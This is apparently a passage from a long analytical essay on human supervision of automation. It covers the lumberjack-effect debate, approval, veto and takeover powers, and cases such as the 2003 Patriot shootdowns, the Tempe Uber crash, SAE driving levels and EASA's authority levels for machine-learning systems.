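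The lumberjack effect is hard to find in those four studies. In an experiment by Calhoun and colleagues, military personnel rerouted drones in a simulator, which wasn't their own line of work, and did worse with more automation even when it was working (−.82). Cummings and Mitchell tested active-duty personnel on a futuristic task and found no significant effect on routine performance or situation awareness. Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers has a zero on all six measures in the meta-analysis. Only Sarter and Schroeder's airline pilots clearly did better with more automation, and the meta-analysis has no values for their experiment on the other measures.

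This is a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show that professionals are immune. Of the four studies, only the one of air traffic controllers has a value for performance after a breakdown. A zero here means only that a difference wasn't significant, which is likely in a small experiment whether or not there is an effect. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three in each condition. The 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference wasn't significant (p = .14), so it also counts as a zero.

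Professionals may still handle failures better than students do. They know the system that the automation controls, and many of them rehearse failures regularly, whereas none of the 18 experiments let people experience a failure in training. But professionals may also be more complacent, since someone who has watched a reliable system for ten years has had far longer to become so than a student has in an afternoon.

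In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a simulator that reproduced a full control room. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either without automation or with a computer system that helped them at one of three degrees of automation. During the tests, a valve failed to close. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on how well the crews dealt with the fault, or on their workload. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall. They concluded that the lumberjack effect had little to offer designers of complex systems.

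Four of the researchers behind the effect, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected mainly that a valve in the plant had failed while the computer system that supported the crews kept working. A working aid ought to help people handle a stuck valve, and a more capable aid might help them more. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives bad guidance, such as suggesting the wrong step.

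This seems right to me as a reading of the prediction, though "wrong thing" is a little harsh on the experiment.

Plant operators have to notice stuck valves while a computer runs the procedure, so the result is useful for that situation, but it can't show how the crews would have coped with a faulty aid.

The measure of situation awareness is also open to question. Crews rated how important various plant parameters were in the current state of the plant, but Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings may partly reflect how well the crews understood the plant in general, although that alone wouldn't explain why the ratings rose with the degree of automation.

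The experiment also had only eight crews. With so few, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is somewhat larger than its standard deviation across crews, so moderate harm from automation could easily have gone unnoticed. The crews reported statistically reliable increases in out-of-the-loop problems (no longer following what the automation is doing) at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance hadn't changed. People are often poor judges of their own performance, but with so few crews, their reports deserved more attention.

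The claimed lumberjack effect combines a gain in routine work with a loss after failure. Wickens and colleagues quote a statement from the 2020 paper that it had no measure of routine performance. But the 2018 article has a zero for routine performance in what appears to be the same experiment, which was then unpublished.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), keeping their conclusion and still warning designers that evidence for the effect in complex work was lacking. The two sides hold similar views on that narrower point. Wickens and colleagues agree that the lack of experienced operators in realistic settings was a drawback of the meta-analysis, and they call the question open. They add that aviation accident reports often point to the same problems. These reports show that professionals can lose track of what their automation is doing, but not how often this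 happens, because they leave out crews that notice the problem in time.

A better test would put professionals in a realistic simulator, measure their routine work, and then have the aid itself fail, by shutting down in some runs and by giving believable but wrong guidance in others. Shutdowns alone would show whether operators can still do the job by hand, but not whether they can tell when they need to take over.

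## Approval, veto and takeover as different powers

A design can give a supervisor three powers, approval, veto and takeover, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if she does nothing. With approval, the machine proposes an action and doesn't carry it out until she agrees. With a veto, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless she stops it within a set time. With takeover, she can resume a task that the machine was performing. If she doesn't, the machine either carries on or reaches its limits and stops, leaving nobody doing the task.

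Suppose the insulin software wants to lower the rate while the nurse is busy with another patient.

| Power | If the nurse never responds | What she must do about a wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The pump keeps the old rate | Refuse the new rate, or leave it waiting |
| Veto | The pump switches to the new rate after, say, two minutes | Cancel within the two minutes |
| Takeover | The software goes on setting rates, or shuts down | Switch to manual and set the rates herself |

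Requiring approval protects the patient from wrong actions but also delays right ones, so it isn't always the safest of the three powers. If the patient's glucose really is falling, the old rate is dangerous, and the software leaves it running until the nurse comes back.

Takeover is the most demanding of the three powers, because the supervisor has to do the job as well as stop the machine. It also takes longer than pressing a button. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers of automated cars need around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to steady the vehicle completely.

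Some machines limit the power to take over. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, contrasts the Airbus A320 with the Boeing 777. Both have software that keeps the aircraft within set flight limits. Pilots of the 777 can push past those limits, while pilots of the A320 have to turn off certain flight control computers first.

The 1994 crash at Nagoya shows that a takeover can fail even when the crew is fully engaged. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 accidentally switched on the mode for abandoning a landing. The automation adjusted the aircraft's trim to climb while the pilots tried to keep descending with the elevator. On that model at that time, pushing against the autopilot through the controls did not override it. The pilots needed to disconnect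 it, but they never realized that it was opposing them. The aircraft pitched up until nearly vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

### Consent, exception and the loop

Aviation researchers call approval "management by consent", and their term "management by exception" mostly corresponds to veto. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, defines management by consent as automation that must ask for explicit consent before it acts. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator overrules it.

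Management by exception is much older than automated veto windows. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace it to business writers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who wanted managers to stop following every detail of the work. An assistant would go through the reports and point out only the unusually good or bad results. In the 1970s, engineers applied the idea to machines, with a computer as the assistant. A manager in this arrangement may never receive notice of a particular action or a countdown for cancelling it. She has to decide for herself that something is going wrong and step in, so her power is closer to takeover than to veto.

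The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are even less precise. People commonly say that a person is in the loop if the machine cannot act without her, and on the loop if it acts while she watches and can stop it. But *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes the human-in-the-loop approach as keeping people able to intervene in every decision cycle. A nurse who can veto every change to the pump's rate would be in the loop by Herrmann's description but on the loop by the common definition. Stating what the pump does when she is out of the room avoids this confusion.

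Herrmann also describes a useful power between a veto and a full takeover. A driver whose car is parking itself sees a group of small children approaching, so she pauses the parking until they have passed and then lets it continue, without having to park the car herself. In Herrmann's account such interventions are always temporary, and the automation visibly resumes by itself, so the user can't forget to switch it back on.

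### The three steps of a veto

To stop a wrong action with a veto, the supervisor has to do three things. She must attend to the notice, recognise that the action is wrong, and cancel it before the window closes. Her chance of stopping a wrong action is

P(stop) = P(*A*) × P(*R* | *A*) × P(*T* | *A* and *R*)

where *A* means that she attends, *R* that she recognises the error, and *T* that she acts in time. The second factor is the chance that she recognises the error given that she attended, and the third is the chance that she acts in time given both. Because the probabilities are conditional, the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

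Olson's review gives cockpit examples of failures in the first two steps, attending to a problem and recognising it. On some aircraft, when pilots enter a new landing runway, the flight computer deletes the height restrictions they had entered for the descent. Pilots tend to check whether the automation has done what they expected, and because they don't expect this deletion, they often don't look for it. In a simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still didn't recognise the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

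In an example with invented figures, a system takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. The supervisor attends to 90 per cent of the notices, recognises half of the wrong actions she attends to, and cancels 80 per cent of those in time. Her chance of stopping a wrong action is .9 × .5 × .8 = .36. She has the authority to stop all 20 wrong actions, but on average she stops 7.2 and lets 12.8 through.

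The formula also shows which improvement would help most. A louder alarm that made her attend to every notice would, alone, raise the number of errors she stops from 7.2 to 8. A window long enough that she was never late would instead raise it to 9, and a better display that let her recognise 80 per cent of the errors rather than half would raise it to about 11.5.

These improvements interact, because a supervisor who checks more carefully will recognise more errors but will be late more often. If a designer measured recognition by giving people unlimited time, measured speed by telling them to press cancel, and then multiplied the results, the answer would overestimate how many wrong actions supervisors would stop in real use. Both measurements have to come from people checking real proposals against the real deadline.

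The example also leaves out right actions that she cancels by mistake. Suppose she wrongly suspects 2 per cent of the right actions she attends to, and again cancels 80 per cent of those she suspects in time. She would stop about 14 right actions, twice as many as the wrong ones she stops.

### Approval, with and without reading

If the same supervisor must instead approve each action, and requests wait indefinitely for her attention, she attends to 18 of the 20 wrong actions. She refuses the nine she recognises as wrong and approves the other nine, while the remaining two stay in the queue. Approval therefore lets nine wrong actions through, compared with 12.8 under the veto. The difference of 3.8 consists of the two she didn't attend to and 1.8 that she would have recognised too late to veto.

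However, 98 of the 980 right actions also wait in the queue. With these figures, approval is better only if letting one wrong action through does more harm than delaying about 26 right ones. That is plausible for insulin dosing, at least when the delay is short, but much less so for sorting email.

The queue also tempts the supervisor to approve requests without reading them. Doing so clears the backlog for the people waiting for those 98 actions, and almost every request deserves approval anyway. The same temptation arises when an AI agent asks its user to approve one command after another.

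| | Veto | Approval, unread requests wait | Approval, unread requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions that go ahead | 12.8 | 9 | 11 |
| Right actions held up | 0 | 98 | 0 |

In the last column she still reads 90 per cent of the requests. If she reads a share *r* and approves the rest without reading it, 20 − 10*r* wrong actions go ahead. When she reads 72 per cent, 12.8 go ahead, so approval does no better than the original veto. When she reads 30 per cent, 17 go ahead.

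This comparison is a little unfair to approval, because a supervisor with a veto may also stop reading. If she read the same share *r* of the notices, 20 − 8*r* wrong actions would go ahead. Approval would still let through 2*r* fewer, entirely because it has no deadline. That difference would be 0.6 of an action if she read 30 per cent of the notices, and zero if she read none.

However, the veto system would record no response to most of the wrong actions, while the approval system would record that the supervisor had personally agreed to them. Approving actions without reading them makes her more responsible for errors that she had almost no chance of catching.

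### Pilots who gave their consent

People don't always know what they are approving, even when they read the request. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately.

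In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, the pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the actions go ahead. They did worst with problems in how the automation carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected. This fits Olson's point about the deleted height restrictions. A pilot who agrees to a new runway is thinking about the runway, so she also consents to a deletion she never considered.

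The researchers blamed the system's poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. In a related doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots also detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question the instruction. The effect of low trust in the automation is more surprising, because one would expect distrust to make people check. It suggests that a general warning not to trust the automation may not help unless pilots know what to look for.

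The experiment shows that requiring a pilot's approval doesn't ensure an informed decision. It doesn't show that a veto would have worked better. Every pilot had the power of consent, and a pilot who didn't foresee an action's side effects would probably have missed them during a countdown too.

Olson and Sarter had earlier surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies* (1998), and most preferred to give consent, usually because it gave them control. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task wasn't critical. This shift is sensible for a trivial task but more worrying for an important one, because the pilots in the later experiment were worst at noticing conflicts under time pressure, and with a veto every conflict they miss goes ahead.

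### When a veto led to more checking

One experiment suggests that a veto can make people check more. In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) asked people to find and repair faults in a simulated spacecraft's air supply. At the lowest level of automation, they had a computerised guide to finding faults. At the medium level, the computer diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair, which they carried out themselves. At the highest level, the computer also carried out the repair, subject to their approval or veto. In 10 per cent of the trials, the computer's help failed completely.

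The automation made people's diagnoses faster and more accurate while it worked, and they felt less busy. When it failed, people at the medium level slowed down more than people at the highest level, which is surprising because designers often choose a medium level to keep operators involved. Lorenz and colleagues looked at which information people had opened and concluded that those at the highest level had used the time they saved on repairs to assess the fault.

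This explanation is plausible. The repair work at the medium level kept people busy without teaching them much about what was wrong. A nurse who has to type each insulin rate into the pump is involved in the same sense, but she might learn more if the software entered the rates and she spent the time looking at the glucose graph.

The result is hard to interpret, though. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the highest level as a system that acted unless the operator vetoed it, and confirm that its users spent more time cross-checking the diagnoses. They also point out that only this group had a fixed interval for the veto, so the groups were under different time pressure. During that interval, people had a reason to check and no repair to do. The extra checking might have come from the power to veto, the scheduled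 pause, or the lighter workload. People's performance also changed considerably with practice, which makes the levels harder to compare.

The 2002 experiment compared a veto with doing the repair oneself. A fairer test of approval against veto would give two groups the same proposals, have the computer carry out the repairs for both, and vary only what happens if people don't respond. The experiment's main test was also a complete breakdown, so it doesn't show how often people would have vetoed a wrong repair.

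Manzey and colleagues used a revised version of the same simulation with 56 engineering students, and their most automated system waited for the operator to confirm before it acted. This time it was the group with the most automation that had trouble returning to manual work after a failure. The two experiments differed in other ways as well, so they don't establish that the veto preserved people's skills and approval eroded them. At most, they show that giving the computer the final step can help or hurt, depending on what operators do with the time this frees.

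### Supervising several drones

Studies of people supervising several unmanned aircraft at once compare consent and exception more directly. The approval queue matters more here, because every aircraft produces requests. Chen and colleagues summarise three of these studies, whose results conflict.

In the first, Ruff and colleagues (2002) had people control one, two or four aircraft and attack targets. Consent gave the best results overall, with more targets destroyed per missile fired and less damage to the aircraft. People were most aware of the situation under consent, less aware under manual control and least aware under management by exception. But when the automation was right only 95 per cent of the time, the consent group felt busier than the exception group because they were double-checking it, so the extra workload was partly a sign that they were using their power properly.

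In 2004, Ruff's team ran another experiment with two or four aircraft. In the consent version, the computer proposed new routes and identified targets. In the exception version, it carried out its proposals after a set time unless the operator overruled it. Consent was no longer significantly better. People under management by exception also felt busier as time pressure rose, while the workload of the consent group stayed about the same. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a computer that acts without permission should save work. This may be because each veto window adds a deadline, while a request for consent can wait until the operator has time. People rarely used the automation, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

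Cummings and Mitchell (2006) put people in charge of four aircraft and varied how often they had to replan. When replanning was frequent, people did worst with the version closest to consent, in which the computer suggested one plan. They couldn't take in all the information and decide what to do first, which the researchers called "cognitive saturation". With a veto, people had a better grasp of what was happening, but not of what would happen next, and they destroyed more targets by mistake.

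That last finding is the most relevant to the three-step calculation, because it concerns wrong actions that a person could have stopped. It also suggests that to veto well, a person must foresee what an action will do as well as understand the current situation. But the finding seems to come from the experiment in the previous section that had only three people in each condition, so it needs to be tested in a larger study.

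The three studies could be consistent if consent works well until requests arrive faster than the operator can consider them, after which she either delays good plans or approves them without much thought. The studies don't establish this, because their tasks and displays also differed. Chen and colleagues match "consent" to anything from level 3 to level 5 of the ten-level scale, and at levels 3 and 4 the operator has to carry out the action herself. Some of the difference between consent and exception may therefore come from having to carry out plans, rather than from whether she has to approve plans or veto them.

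### Knowing when to step in

With a veto window, the supervisor at least knows when she has to decide. Without one, she must also judge when to intervene, and Dekker and Woods argue that this can put her in a double bind. If she steps in early, she has little evidence that she needs to, but if she waits until the evidence is clear, she may be unable to do much.

As a problem develops, a supervisor may become more likely to recognise it but less likely to be able to fix it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after one minute she has a .2 chance of recognising the problem and a .9 chance of fixing it if she does. After three minutes the chances are .6 and .5, and after five minutes .9 and .1. Her overall chance of success is then .18 if she decides after one minute, .30 after three and .09 after five. Three minutes is the best of these times, but she still fails 70% of the time.

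Dekker and Woods studied this with four experienced air traffic controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot. The participants worked under proposed rules that would let flight crews choose their own routes while controllers dealt with exceptions. In one scenario, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its height just after its crew said they were about to climb. Rush-hour traffic was approaching on routes that crossed its path.

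One controller suggested taking control of all the incoming aircraft, and another said this would be "a mad scramble". They considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre first, but that would overwhelm the controller with messages. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would leave the ones behind free to do something unexpected. They couldn't usefully warn the others about the silent aircraft, because nobody knew where it was going. Eventually one of them asked whether they had to do anything, since they didn't have "all the parameters".

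The participants had no strict time limit and could discuss the problem with colleagues, so a controller working alone in real time would presumably have found it harder. But the group was small and looked at still pictures of a radar screen, and the researchers had designed the incident to be difficult. The study shows that the double bind can occur, but not how often it would.

An alarm is of limited help because someone has to choose its threshold, and Dekker and Woods argue that designers typically set it too early or too late. They also think experience may not solve the problem, because a controller who intervenes early never finds out whether the aircraft would have resolved the situation without her. She may gradually relax until a close call frightens her into intervening early again.

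### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three people aboard. In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*.

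The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the operators' screen showed it coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the inquiry, they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

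The crew launched the missile themselves, so their power was closer to approval than to veto. In principle, the Tornado would have been safe if they had done nothing. But they believed that doing nothing might kill them, so they had limited time to decide whether to approve the launch. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could not have known this, and waiting would have been a terrible choice if the original classification had been right.

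The crew were watching the track and reacted to it within the minute, but they failed at the second step. The screen was wrong, and the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had a poor picture of the other traffic in the area.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It described the system's operation as largely automatic, a design meant for heavy missile attacks. The war involved only nine ballistic missile engagements but some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, with about 60 Patriot units in the area. The Board estimated that these units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to occur.

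The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. In the Tornado's case, the operators were already involved, so better displays and training would probably have mattered more than extra control.

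## Human roles in driving, aviation and medical scales

The scales for cars, aircraft and medical software give the person roles and duties, which the ten-level list mostly lacks, because the people using these systems need to know what to do. A driver needs to know whether she may look away from the road, and a hospital needs to know whether a doctor must read the scan. The scales are often vague about how much time they give the person, and they rarely include a way to check whether she can do the job.

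### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the scale for cars as standard J3016, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021). *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 began as a common technical vocabulary and later expanded to recognise the human roles in driving automation.

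The levels depend on who controls the car's steering and speed, who watches the road and responds to what happens there, and who provides the fallback. The fallback means taking over, or bringing the car to a safe stop, when the system fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Role of the person while the system is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
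| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Driver, who supervises |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Driver, who supervises |
| 3 | System | System | Person | "Fallback-ready user" |
| 4 | System | System | System | Passenger, under the conditions the system is designed for |
| 5 | System | System | System | Passenger, wherever a person could drive |

Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry ahead. At level 2 the car may brake for it, but the driver must watch the road and brake if the car doesn't. At level 3 the car must detect the mattress. The person behind the wheel may read, but she must take over when the car signals her to. She must also respond to an obvious fault, such as a broken suspension, even if the car gives no warning.

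J3016 calls this state "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring. A fallback-ready user can notice a request to intervene without having followed the traffic, just as someone can hear a phone ring without watching the phone.

Between levels 2 and 3, the job of detecting problems passes largely from the person to the machine. A level 2 driver must judge for herself when to intervene, and she faces the same difficulty that Dekker and Woods described for air traffic controllers. A level 3 user mostly waits for an alarm. Her task is easier to define, but the arrangement works only if the system can detect when it has reached its limits. If the software classifies the mattress as a shadow, it will not alert her, and she has no duty to be watching the road.

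According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the 2021 revision clarified the distinction between levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. A remote driver drives the vehicle from elsewhere. A remote assistant gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, for instance by confirming that it may pass a parked van, but the vehicle continues to drive itself. The assistant may see the scene only through the vehicle's own cameras, so she has less independent evidence than someone sitting in the vehicle.

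A car can change levels during a journey. It might be at level 3 in a motorway queue and at level 2 once the queue clears. The person in the driver's seat must be available to take over at level 3 but must watch the road constantly at level 2, so she has to know which feature is on.

### Ten seconds to take over

J3016 gives no exact time for a takeover, but a level 3 system is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting one. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which came into force in 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems of this type. Under the regulation, if the driver doesn't respond to a request, the car must start bringing itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

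The regulation also requires a test of the driver, which is unusual among these scales. The car must check that she is in her seat with the belt fastened and detect at least two signs in the last thirty seconds that she is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Any film playing on the car's own screen must stop when the request begins. These checks can show that she is awake and present, but not that she understands the traffic well enough to take over the driving.

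How long drivers need to take over from automation depends heavily on what researchers measure. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages for particular conditions ranged from under one second to nearly twenty. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

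Most of these figures measure how long the driver took to begin intervening. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds and still not know whether there is a motorcycle in the next lane. The earlier figure of up to 40 seconds is for steadying the vehicle completely, so it doesn't contradict an average below three seconds for beginning to intervene.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people use an automated car in a simulator and resume control when prompted in non-emergency conditions. Half of the takeovers happened within about 4.6 seconds when people had been watching the system, and within about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest takeover took about 26 seconds. Some people may have been slow because nothing forced them to hurry, but the spread matters more to a designer than the middle value, because a time limit that suits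 the typical driver can be too short for slower ones.

At level 2, the car issues no takeover request, so the driver has no set period in which to take over. The time she has depends on the road situation, and she loses some of it while wondering whether the car will react by itself. Her driving test doesn't show how well she will manage, because it didn't involve watching a car drive itself for an hour.

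### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

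The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

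The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it verified the danger, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was expected to handle whatever happened during that second. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg. Uber had also turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking for whenever Uber's system was driving.

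The operator had been looking down at a mobile phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the impact. The Board found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because the phone distracted her. It added that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about complacency. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the footage. In the autumn before the crash, it had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The Board also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's impaired state as she crossed the road outside a pedestrian crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

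The case also shows how a level can misdescribe the job of the person in the seat. Under J3016, the level depends on what the designers intend the finished feature to do, so a prototype of a level 4 system counts as level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. For crash reports, the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, similarly counts a prototype as an automated driving system if the mature version is meant to be one, "regardless of the presence of a safety operator".

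This rule is reasonable for classifying technology, since a company shouldn't be able to move its robotaxi down two levels by hiring someone to sit in it. But under the scale, a person in a level 4 car is a passenger, while the operator in Tempe had to watch the road as constantly as a level 2 driver. The level would therefore have misled anyone who wanted to know what the operator had to do. They would have needed SAE's separate guidance for test drivers, J3018, or Uber's own instructions.

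### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

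Elish's main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but the control room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. She points out that public accounts focused on the operators' and pilots' mistakes much more than on the designs and training that had put them in that position.

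The Tempe case seems to fit the pattern. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

The best reply is that this operator could have prevented the death. The Board found that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Roughly calculated, the stopping distance supports this. At 45 miles per hour the car covered about 20 metres a second. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking, a driver needs around 60 metres to stop, so she would have had to begin reacting about three seconds before the impact. Merely slowing down might have given Herzberg time to get across. Unlike an ordinary motorist who had misunderstood an advertisement, the operator was paid by Uber to watch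 the road, but she had a phone in view instead. If nobody held her responsible, other operators would have less reason to watch.

I think this reply refutes the claim that she could hardly have prevented the crash, but not Elish's point about where the blame falls. Fitts and his colleagues had warned in 1951 that people watch badly when little happens, and Uber could have read Bainbridge on the same subject. Suppose a hundred trained people each spent months of uneventful nights in that seat, and forty were looking away at the critical moment. Each of the forty would have neglected a duty. But a company that relied on all hundred to keep watching would have made the larger mistake, because it could have predicted the rate of lapses and added a second person or an attention alarm.

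The Board's report is a partial exception to the pattern because it traced the company's failures to an inadequate safety culture. The criminal case fits better, because a court has to ask what one defendant did, so it may never consider how many other people would have done the same.

### Aviation's levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies systems that use machine learning mainly by how much authority the user keeps. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The agency derived its levels from the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, then subdivided the automatic functions by how the person oversees them.

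| EASA level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Software predicts an aircraft's rate of climb for a controller |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full | Pilot accepts or changes a suggested radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically, under the user's direction | Full | Pilot abandons a landing that the system had decided to continue |
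| 2B | Decides and acts, under supervision | Partial | Pilot shares tasks with a virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Limited, after an alert | Operator of a drone fleet ends one drone's flight |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | Not applicable | Nobody oversees the flight |

Level 1B covers several steps of the ten-level scale, from listing every alternative to suggesting a single one. EASA explicitly includes systems that present only some of the possible alternatives. A pilot who sees two of five suitable airports has full authority, but she may not know about the other three.

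At level 2A the system can decide to continue a landing, but the pilot has full authority because she can overrule it at any time. EASA calls this arrangement "directed". The user can actively monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. Cross-checking is important because it lets the user find out whether the system is right, as well as stop it.

EASA's definition of the "supervised" arrangement at level 2B keeps the user's ability to intervene in every action but doesn't mention cross-checking every decision. Instead, the user and the system are supposed to share situation awareness, a phrase EASA uses for convenience while conceding that a machine doesn't literally have any. For the pilot, sharing it means knowing what the virtual co-pilot has taken into account. This is useful, but if both rely on the same faulty sensor, they can agree and both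 be wrong.

In EASA's example of level 2B, the pilot and the system descend an aircraft together. The system manages the speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. The pilot does not interfere with the throttles, but EASA also treats the ability to intervene in every decision or action as a strong prerequisite for level 2. Both can be true because the pilot can have this ability without normally using it. To use it, she must recognise an abnormal speed while managing attitude and trim, and then take over a task that usually belongs to the system.

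At level 3A, the operator can override the system only after an alert, and only where safety or security requires it. Her role resembles that of the fallback-ready user in a car, although she may be remote and supervising several aircraft. In both cases, the system has to detect the problem first. If one drone in a fleet of twenty drifts off course without raising an alert, the operator may have no reason to look at it.

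At level 2, the user gives up some authority to the system but remains accountable for the operation throughout. EASA thinks the existing accountability arrangements still work at this level, but that level 3 will need special consideration because the system then has full authority. However, the pilot already has only partial authority at level 2B. If she is held accountable for a mistaken decision that the virtual co-pilot made in what EASA calls "relative independence", she is in much the same position as the one Elish describes, unless she had a fair chance to recognise the mistake.

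A system's EASA level is fixed, unlike a car's. The applicant takes the highest level the system's capabilities reach and must choose the higher one when in doubt. The virtual co-pilot would stay at level 2B even on a flight where it only held the speed. The rule stops manufacturers from getting a lower level by describing only the quiet parts of a flight, but a pilot can't learn from the level what she has to watch at a given moment. For that she needs to know the set of tasks the system has at that time, which EASA calls the allocation pattern.

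The classification doesn't specify how many seconds a user has to intervene, or set a pass mark for the user. Other parts of the guidance come closer to addressing the user's ability. An applicant must identify each user's role, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training and skills. The scenarios must cover degraded operation as well as normal flights, and user representatives should take part in the design and testing. EASA also wants the system to give people understandable and reliable information about how it produced its results, at a suitable time and level of detail. An assumption about skill is weaker than a measurement, but the regulator can question it once the applicant has written it down.

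### EASA's newer proposals

EASA has since gone beyond the 2024 paper, mostly in drafts. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications cover EASA's level 1 (assistance) and level 2 (human-AI teaming), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A further proposal, due in 2026, was to connect them to the rules for each part of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says it classifies systems by their level of authority and uses safety impact as an additional criterion.

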